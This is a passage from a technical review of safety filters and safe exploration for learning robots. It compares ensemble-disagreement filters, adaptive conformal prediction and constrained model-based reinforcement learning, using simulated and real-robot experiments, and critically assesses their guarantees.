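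Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the threshold ε. In a task with stacked blocks, they held back 100 trajectories from training for calibration. For each one, they found the level below which 95% of its disagreement values lay, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is then at least a 95% probability that disagreement stays below ε in at least 95% of the steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none.

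The task was to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. A harder version varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. The table shows how often the same task policy failed or did not finish:

| | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Standard blocks, no filter | 41% | 1% |
| Standard blocks, filter without disagreement | 30% | 1% |
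| Standard blocks, UNISafe | 20% | 8% |
| Varied blocks, no filter | 52% | 0% |
| Varied blocks, filter without disagreement | 49% | 0% |
| Varied blocks, UNISafe | 22% | 14% |

With standard blocks, UNISafe overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the filter without disagreement. Seo and colleagues also tried a version that did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. It had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but left 28% of the tasks unfinished.

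The largest improvement came on a real arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower. The arm replayed 50 recorded motions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter that did not use disagreement and in 8% with UNISafe.

UNISafe helps most when the training data have gaps. In a driving task with 1,000 safe training trajectories and 50 random ones, the filter without disagreement classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. With 500 random trajectories, which included many more failures, the two filters were equally accurate.

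Sometimes even the safe policy's action has a disagreement above ε. Seo and colleagues then have the robot halt and wait for a person, as it did when they drastically changed the appearance of the Jenga scene. Halting is sensible for an arm beside a tower, but a quadrotor in the air would fall if it stopped its motors.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong even in situations its training data cover. Later experiments show that errors can be large even when disagreement between models is low, both over long rollouts and within a single step.

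When errors compound in an ensemble that predicts physical quantities such as positions and speeds, the rollout usually becomes unstable and the members disagree more and more. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that latent rollouts can behave differently. They studied the kind of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making two different legged bodies run, and making a third hop. For each task, they trained five world models from different random starting points, each with an ensemble of five networks.

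For each model, they chose ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. From each state they ran ten rollouts of 50 steps. To measure the physical error, they trained a decoder to read the body's position from the latent state, and compared that position with the simulator's after the same actions.

The physical error grew whether the model started from a familiar or an unfamiliar state, but the disagreement did not. The disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. When the model received a new image at every step, its error from unfamiliar states shrank.

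Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined latent states drifting towards parts of the latent space that the training data cover well. Suppose a rover starts to skid on ice, which its training data hardly cover. After a few imagined steps, the latent state may represent a rover braking normally on rock. The members make similar predictions about braking on rock, so the disagreement is low, although the real rover is still sliding.

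The models also overestimated rewards, probably because the well-covered regions contained mostly successful behaviour. A planner relying on such rollouts would therefore get high reward estimates with low estimated uncertainty.

The evidence for the drift itself is weaker than the evidence for its effects. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings, and they tested only one family of world models. They also selected the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so some decline in disagreement was to be expected, because extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This does not explain why the error kept growing while the disagreement stayed low. UNISafe checks only one step ahead when the robot is running, but in the block task its safety value came from imagined rollouts of up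 to 30 steps, so the same drift could have made that value too optimistic.

Even one step ahead, disagreement can stay low when the dynamics change. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's disagreement measure hardly changed, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement at different positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

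The members had all learned the old speed from the same data. If they predict that the car will advance 4.9 to 5.1 cm and it actually advances 7.5 cm, the error is more than ten times the spread of their predictions.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured the effect on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Their three networks predicted the next latent state from the last three images, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action. In each of 200 rollouts per condition, they changed the physics partway through and compared the rollout with an otherwise identical one without the change. The table shows the factor by which each quantity changed. The observed prediction error is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computed from the next image.

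| Change | Physical error | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction switched from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happened | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did.

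To find out why, Khan and Šiljak altered the networks' inputs. The predictions depended on the block's position but not on how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. Because none of the networks used this evidence, it could not make their predictions differ, so a larger or more varied ensemble would probably not help. The disagreement between the networks mainly followed how much the block was moving.

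The result comes from a single task, and the three networks had much less training than the published model they were based on, although Khan and Šiljak found that the published model also doesn't account for the block's response. Under normal conditions, the networks' disagreement still ranked one-step predictions by their physical error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. It can therefore help identify difficult predictions, even if it doesn't detect that the world has changed.

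These findings are compatible with UNISafe's success on the varied blocks. Changing a block's size changes the images, and a block that moves unusually may soon reach a position that the training data do not cover. Disagreement fails when familiar images and actions lead to unfamiliar results, as on a patch of ice that looks like wet rock.

### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal propose a filter that relies on the observed prediction error instead. At every step it does the following:

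1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers once the new image has arrived, and adds this error to a list.
2. It chooses a radius q large enough to cover most of the errors on the list.
3. It predicts the latent state to which the proposed action would lead, and searches for the lowest safety value within a distance q of that prediction.
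4. If this lowest value is above the threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.2, so the robot takes the action. With a radius of 2, the lowest value is 0.1, so the safe policy takes over. Poor recent predictions increase the radius, which makes the filter stricter without changing the world model or the safety value.

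Ordinary conformal prediction could set the radius if new errors came from the same source as the old ones. They don't when the car enters a slippery zone. Adaptive conformal inference therefore adjusts the radius after every step. It keeps track of a level α, which is the share of past errors that the radius may leave out, and updates it by the rule

new α = old α + λ(target − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. If α is 0.2 and the error exceeds the radius, α falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16. With 24 errors on the list, the radius is then the 21st smallest instead of the 20th. If the error is within the radius, α rises to 0.21 and the radius can shrink.

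Each miss lowers α by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so α stays steady only if about one step in five is a miss, which is the target. With these settings, the share of misses after T steps is within 17/T of 0.2, however the errors arise. That allows up to 37% misses in 100 steps, but less than 22% in 1,000.

The radius also needs an upper limit, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible. Cao and Bansal set this limit from recorded trajectories. Before the filter has collected any errors, it uses the full limit, so it starts out cautious. The limit weakens the guarantee on misses. For their simulated arm, the guarantee is that, with 95% probability, misses occur in at most 47% of the steps of a 100-step run. This bounds how often the radius is too small rather than how often the robot fails, and a single miss at the wrong moment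 can cause an accident.

An earlier filter, presented in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), applies the same updating rule to a different error. It compares the safety value that the network assigned to an action with the value recomputed after the next image. If the first value was too high, the filter requires a larger margin. In the long run, at most a chosen share of the task policy's actions lead to a safety value below the threshold. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the learned safety value, which may itself be wrong.

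For several steps after the car entered the slippery zone, the recomputed values were no lower than the original ones, so the error stayed at zero, the filter did not adapt, and the car hit the obstacle. The value network had learned from rollouts in the same incorrect world model, so its estimates were consistent with each other but not with the real motion. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the safe policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

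### Tests on robot arms

Cao and Bansal next compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others.

They then created larger errors by delaying the images by up to four steps, or by making the world model's time step twice or half as long as it should be. Under these conditions, their filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than the filters of Nakamura and colleagues and Huriot and colleagues. UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many tasks unfinished, because its disagreement was above the threshold so often that the safe policy kept intervening and the arm stalled.

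Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. They point out that an unfinished task is less harmful than an irreversible failure. By that standard, UNISafe did better than their filter in this test.

A real robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a landing anywhere else counted as a failure. Four filters each monitored 20 recorded motions that had failed and 20 that had succeeded, under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A good filter had to prevent the failures without spoiling the successes.

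Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the filters from Nakamura and colleagues and from Huriot and colleagues prevented hardly any. UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, because the jerk was an unfamiliar action and raised both the disagreement and the prediction error.

Under the third condition, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second, and the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. The old images still resembled the training data, so the ensemble members made similar predictions even though those predictions were wrong.

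The recorded motions continued unchanged whatever the filters did, so the tests couldn't show whether UNISafe would have stalled this arm too, as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but less than the 67 milliseconds available.

Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The filter can respond to an error only after it occurs. Starting from a level of 0.2, the radius can need five misses in a row to reach its limit. At 15 steps per second, five misses last a third of a second, in which a rover moving at 3 m/s covers a metre. Their guarantee on misses also assumes that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones used to set the limit. This can be false once the filter intervenes, because the recorded trajectories may contain no recovery actions.

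Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of danger. In one run it rose briefly because the tomato was bouncing in the dustpan, which is hard to predict but harmless. Conversely, if the latent state leaves out a dangerous quantity, such as the temperature of the pan in the wax experiment, the predictions can match every image while the danger grows.

### The cost of caution

A comparison of safety filters has to count the safe actions they reject, because a filter that rejects every action never approves a dangerous one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* did this for three designs, using a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block placed at random in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. When a filter rejects a push, the ball brakes.

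The designs differ in how they use the safety labels. In the first, the world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns to judge safety from the world model's latent state. In the second, the world model also learns to predict the labels, so that its latent state should retain information that matters for safety. The third keeps the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns only from the labels.

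Each filter had the same calibration target of accepting no more than 2% of dangerous actions. In the table, a mixed cell is a group of similar latent states and actions that contains both safe and dangerous examples. The last two rows come from runs with the planner, and the row for goals counts only runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate encoder |
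|---|---|---|---|
| Safe examples in mixed cells | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block hazards only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The first two filters refused almost twice as many safe actions as the third and were much worse at detecting the block. The 2% target applies to all dangerous actions together, so those filters could meet it by recognising the walls and refusing many pushes of every kind, while missing a large share of the hazards the block caused.

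A further test used 600 pairs of scenes identical except for the position of the block, so the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the world model without labels never distinguished the two scenes, rejecting both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs, although its latent state had only 20 numbers instead of 192. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the share of correct pairs only from 0 to 10%.

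The filters refused far more safe actions as the share of dangerous actions they could accept fell. The filter on the world model without labels refused 4% of safe actions when it could accept 20% of dangerous ones, 30% when it could accept 2%, and 67% when it could accept 0.2%. With the separate encoder, the figures were 4%, 16% and 28%. Some of these refusals come from errors in the classifiers. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

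Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, and 48% of all runs ended in a collision. With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached as many goals and avoided most of the collisions. The other two filters led to even fewer collisions, partly because they often kept the ball from making progress.

The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The calibration used random pushes, but a planner chooses its pushes by searching for a fast route, so the 2% target may not hold for those pushes.

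## How safely do robots and simulated agents learn in practice?

Gaussian processes become too slow for robots with many joints or with cameras. To let such robots explore safely, researchers replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and keep as much of the safety proof as they can. Several of the resulting algorithms come with theorems, but these cover idealised versions of the algorithms rather than the versions tested. The evidence for their safety is therefore mostly experimental, and most of the experiments are in simulators.

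### Exploring under a limit on expected cost

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the robot ignores its task and looks for the policy that leads through the most uncertain states. It is pessimistic about safety, considering only policies that keep the expected total cost within the limit d under every plausible model. Among these, it chooses optimistically, using whichever plausible model predicts the most informative run. As data rule out models, more policies pass the safety test. In the second phase, the robot applies the same test but maximises reward.

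The first phase is there because a robot that pursues only reward may never collect the data it needs. Suppose the fastest route to the rover's goal crosses gravel that the rover has not tested. If the rover already knows a safe route over rock, it may keep using that route and never learn that the gravel is safe too.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost limit, and that the robot finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely. Finding that policy takes a finite number of episodes, but the number can be enormous. In their formula, it grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

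For robots with cameras, they use an ensemble of latent world models. Finding the worst plausible model is too hard there, so they plan with sampled predictions and replace the cost c(s, a) by

c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖,

where σ is the ensemble's disagreement. A large enough λ makes the estimated cost at least as high as the true one, but As and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the Gaussian process version never broke the limits during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that planned with the average model did. The camera version drove simulated robots to goals among hazards in Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, and violated the constraint much less than three other algorithms did.

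The benchmark's limit is lenient. It allows an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step run, and As and colleagues estimated the average from 50 runs at a time. If 99 runs each have a cost of 10 and the hundredth has a cost of 1,000, the average is 19.9, which is within the limit.

The constraint can also speed up learning. On a task that rewarded the robot only for balancing the pole near the centre of the track, it learned a good policy from one million steps of safe exploration. Without the constraint, it failed after one million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million, because it had more states to explore.

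A separate exploration phase may earn very little reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid it with an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts from a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. This prior policy serves as the backup controller. Before each action, the robot checks whether

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(t−1)c_{t−1} + γᵗQ(s_t, a_t) < d.

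The first terms are the discounted costs so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum is below d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the prior policy.

Suppose the limit is 25, the costs so far add up to 15, and the last term is 12. The sum is 27, which exceeds the limit, so the robot follows the prior policy. If 4 of those 12 points are a penalty for uncertainty and new data remove it, the sum falls to 23 and the robot may take the action that was previously blocked.

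The exploring policy trains mainly in the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. The exploring policy thus learns to avoid the switch wherever it can safely earn more itself. Without early termination, the robot still ran up high costs on both tasks in the comparison. SOOPER also adds a reward for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while it works on the task. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per episode during learning, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

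The uncertainty penalty in their safety theorem would be hard to use. It contains the weight

λ = Cγ(1 + √m)β / ((1 − γ)n),

where m is the number of state coordinates, n is the standard deviation of the noise, β is the width of the error bars, and C is the larger of the maximum cost and a constant from the kernel. With γ = 0.99, m = 7, β = 9.1, n = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is about 33,000. An uncertainty of 0.001 in a single step would then add 33 to the estimated cost, more than a whole budget of 25, and the robot would never leave its prior policy. In tests on the cart and pole, Wendl and colleagues instead compared several chosen weights. Higher ones made the robot respect the limit more reliably, and lower ones earned more reward.

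SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks tested, using prior policies trained under different dynamics from those in the test. For a race car, the training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, which the test simulator included. SOOPER also kept the average cost within the limit when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed the actions, which ranged from −1 to 1.

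A simpler backup controller can be equally safe but slow down learning. On a navigation task with an unusually small goal, a robot that braked whenever the check failed also stayed within the limit, but it learned more slowly than one whose prior policy could already navigate.

### How many models have to agree?

Vignola and colleagues require each policy to satisfy the cost limit in every model in a finite sampled set, rather than using a penalty. They draw these models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode, they clip any part of a sampled model that lies outside the new error bars.

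The proof needs at least one sample to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples M must be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Here B is the norm bound from the Gaussian process proofs, and φ(ζ) is a positive number that grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 8,900 samples for a state of four numbers and 3.6 million for seven, even without φ(ζ).

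It can't be left out, because ζ has to be tiny. To allow for the gap between the closest sample and the truth, the proof lowers the cost limit by

ζ√m T²C/n,

where T is the number of steps in a run and C is now the maximum cost per step. With m = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and n = 0.1, this is 200,000ζ. If the designers want to give up no more than 5 points of a budget of 25, ζ can be at most 0.000025. Very few random functions stay that close to the true dynamics everywhere, so the required number of samples is far higher than the figures above.

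Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples when the model was a Gaussian process and five networks when it was an ensemble. They describe the ensemble version as a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply.

A few samples may still be enough when it is known in advance which model errors are dangerous. A rover that can stop in time on slippery ground can also stop on ground with more grip, so it needs only one sampled model whose friction is at or below the true value. If five models are independent and each has an even chance of meeting this condition, the probability that none does is 1 in 32. However, the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they are not independent and can all overestimate the grip. The theorem requires so many samples because it covers dynamics for which nobody knows in advance which errors are dangerous.

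The main Gaussian process tests also departed from the theory by drawing a new error at every time step instead of keeping one sampled function for a whole run. This is faster, but it can make a lasting error look less serious. Suppose the speed the rover loses per braking step is uncertain by 0.05 m/s. If the ground is more slippery than expected, the same error recurs at each step and adds up to 0.25 m/s after five steps. Independent errors partly cancel and typically add up to only 0.11 m/s. Vignola and colleagues compared both methods on the pendulum and the cart and pole. Neither led to a violation, so these tasks don't reveal any difference in safety.

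In the main tests, enforcing the limit only under the average model led to violations on both tasks. The ensemble version stayed within the limit in every episode on five larger simulated tasks, with 25 learning runs on each. On the cart and pole, larger ensembles kept the cost further below the limit but performed slightly worse.

### Trying to avoid every failure

A limit on average cost is of little use to a robot that cannot survive a single failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety filter that tries to avoid all failures. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

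1. It trains an ensemble on all the data collected so far.
2. It trains a filter in simulated runs of that model. A run ends if the robot fails or if the model becomes too uncertain.
3. Once the filter passes a test in the model, a second policy learns the task behind it, using both the model and the real environment.
4. It adds the new data to the old. The region in which the model is certain grows, so the next filter can be less strict.

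UNISafe, the latent safety filter that relies on ensemble disagreement, also treats high uncertainty as a failure. In Dyna-SAuR, however, the model and the filter keep improving as the robot explores.

For a cart with a single motor, the filter outputs a number u between −1 and 1. Its sign selects a direction, and its size determines how strict the filter is. If forces range from −1 to 1, the cart may apply only forces of at least 2|u| − 1 in the selected direction. With u = 0.75, the force must be at least 0.5, so a proposed force of 0.2 becomes 0.5. With u = 0.1, any force of at least −0.8 is allowed. Training penalises large values of |u| to discourage unnecessary intervention. With several motors, a plane separates the permitted actions from the forbidden ones in the same way.

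The filter earns 1 point for each safe and certain step and loses 1/(1 − γ) points when the run leaves that region. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 100 points. From the expected total Q, Eisele and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average time until this happens:

ln[(1 − (1 − γ)Q)/2] / ln γ.

A total of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a total of 90 to at least 298. These are bounds on the average, so some runs may fail much sooner. They also hold only for the exact value of Q, which a network has to estimate, and they apply to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

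The tests of Dyna-SAuR used two simulated tasks with ten learning runs each. In one, a cart had to reach a position near the end of its track without letting its pole tilt more than 24 degrees. In the other, a two-legged walker with a state of 17 numbers had to stay within limits on height and tilt. Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as each of the three methods it was compared with, and at most one failure per learning run on the cart task. A method without a safety mechanism earned the most reward on both tasks.

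Eisele and colleagues also checked the model's predictions on two slices of the cart's state space. Every prediction that counted as certain was off by less than 0.01. Many uncertain predictions were accurate too, so the filter was stricter than necessary. The check used the same unchanging simulator as the training data, but an ensemble can remain certain when the dynamics change. Updating the filter is also slow, since training it once took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for the walker on a powerful graphics processor.

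Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use more prior knowledge by starting from known equations of motion and learning only the remaining error. Unlike earlier methods that let this error depend only on the state, theirs also lets it depend on the action. If the rover's equations assume a friction of 0.6, one step of braking with command u, from 0 to 1, should reduce its speed by 0.59u m/s. On ground with a friction of 0.3, it reduces the speed by only 0.29u m/s. The error is about 0.3u, which a function of the state alone cannot represent because it depends on the braking command.

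The model is a weighted sum of sines and cosines of the state, each multiplied by an action or by 1. The robot finds the weights by a form of least squares, and the computation needed to solve for them does not grow with the amount of data. Because the action enters the model only as a multiplier, the computer can also solve the safety problem efficiently.

The safety condition is a discrete-time control barrier function, so the margin h may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. After each step, the robot compares the condition's predicted value with the observed value. Adaptive conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a safety allowance q, and the next action must satisfy the condition with at least q to spare.

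The word "certifiable" in the title needs qualification because the safety theorem assumes that each error stays within the allowance with the chosen probability, while the adaptive rule alone controls only the long-run share of misses. The method also needs a correct barrier function and an exact measurement of the state. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulation, on a cart and pole and on a quadrotor.

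### Learning behind a filter that is already correct

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does not learn a dynamics model. It instead assumes that a perfect safety filter is already available. The robot can then use any reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats the filter as part of the robot's environment.

A safety filter can replace each unsafe action a robot proposes with a safe one and leave safe actions unchanged. With such a filter, the robot provably never fails during learning, and it can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy because all safe behaviour is still available to it. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, agents using the filter had no observed violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of agents trained without it.

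The theorem also helps explain why some filters make robots perform badly. Goodall and Belardinelli's filter kept a hopping robot standing still because its backup controller had a very small safe set. A filter that used the largest possible safe set would have let the robot hop wherever hopping was safe.

A perfect filter requires knowing every state from which the robot can stay safe forever, and which actions keep it in those states under every possible outcome. A robot on unknown ground lacks this knowledge. For the rover, it includes the exact friction. If the friction estimate is too low, the filter brakes too early, which is safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees the best performance. An estimate that is too high can let the rover fall. The dynamics must also stay the same, and every run must start in a safe state.

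### What the robots had before the count began

Reported violation counts usually don't account for the preparation the robot needed. The table lists what each method started with.

| Method | Data or knowledge at the start |
|---|---|
| As and colleagues, camera version | 200,000 steps without safety penalties, or 300,000 steps in a different simulator |
| Wendl and colleagues | A conservative policy from a simulator or from recorded data (2 million steps on one simulated task) |
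| Vignola and colleagues, ensemble version | Recorded data, in the simulated tests possibly from an unsafe policy |
| Eisele and colleagues | 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without safety constraints |
| Zhou and colleagues | Approximate equations of motion and a barrier function |
| Oh and colleagues | A perfect safety filter |

The walker's 4 million steps of data are 100 times the number it takes in one cycle of safe learning. They come from at least 8,000 runs, since a run lasts at most 500 steps. Eisele and colleagues collected them with a controller that could step forward and keep its balance, but they disturbed its actions and replaced every second one with a random action. They needed this much data because the filter must evaluate a large share of all possible actions in each state, and the walker's actions have six dimensions.

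The comparison with the other methods is still fair, because they received the same data or the same number of uncounted practice steps. But the hundredfold reduction applies only to failures after this preparation. A rover could gather such data in a simulator or somewhere a mistake does no harm, but it would then depend on the new ground being similar. As and colleagues argue that a supervised warm-up is realistic, which is true if the supervisor can catch the robot.

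### The tests on a real car

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both tested their methods on a small remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, and its controller chose a new action 60 times a second. Both groups scored collisions with the tyres according to the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision counted for more than a gentle touch.

| | Wendl and colleagues, prior from a simulator | Wendl and colleagues, prior from recorded data | Vignola and colleagues |
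|---|---|---|---|
| How the state was measured | External motion capture | External motion capture | External motion capture |
| Change of surface during learning | None described | None described | None described |
| Learning runs | 5 | 5 | 3, with 75 episodes each |
| Reported violations | Average cost within the limit, no count of collisions | Average cost within the limit, no count of collisions | Average cost within the limit, no count of collisions |

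The car's reward roughly doubled during learning when the prior came from a simulator. The prior from recorded data used 25,000 steps of real driving. Vignola and colleagues started from a data set of the same size, collected with a safe but suboptimal policy.

These tests are closer to the rover's situation than the simulations in that the car learned the behaviour of real tyres on a real floor, which its simulator had only approximated. To handle delays in the motors and motion capture, Vignola and colleagues gave the networks the last five measurements and actions, which raised the input from nine numbers to 45. They also tested a version that enforced the limit only on the average of the ensemble's cost estimates. It had higher costs during learning, so pessimism helped on hardware too.

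The measurements were much better than a rover would get, though. A motion-capture system tracked the car with cameras around the room, so the position estimate did not drift as it would if it were calculated from wheel turns. The car also did not have to recognise the ground or infer a hidden danger from its own sensors. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the biased slopes and missing quantities that make models learned from onboard sensors unreliable.

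The experiments also lack a changing surface. The closest test, by As and colleagues, was in simulation. They trained a robot in one simulator, then changed its motor strength and the floor's damping and let it continue learning. Without pessimism and the special solver they use to enforce the constraint, the robot sometimes violated it after the change. But the change happened between two stages of training, whereas a rover can drive onto ice in the middle of a run. Chang and colleagues had a real hopping robot learn on several surfaces, but it was mounted on a rail and could not fall over.

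The reported costs also can't be converted into a probability of failure. Vignola and colleagues set the cost limit at 15 so that the car could touch the tyres lightly, and an average below that limit does not rule out a hard collision in a single episode. Even if none of the 225 episodes in their three learning runs had included a collision, a collision rate of up to 1.3% per episode would still be compatible with the result at 95% confidence, assuming the episodes were independent and equally risky. At that upper rate, a rover beside a drop would fall in about 13 of every thousand episodes.
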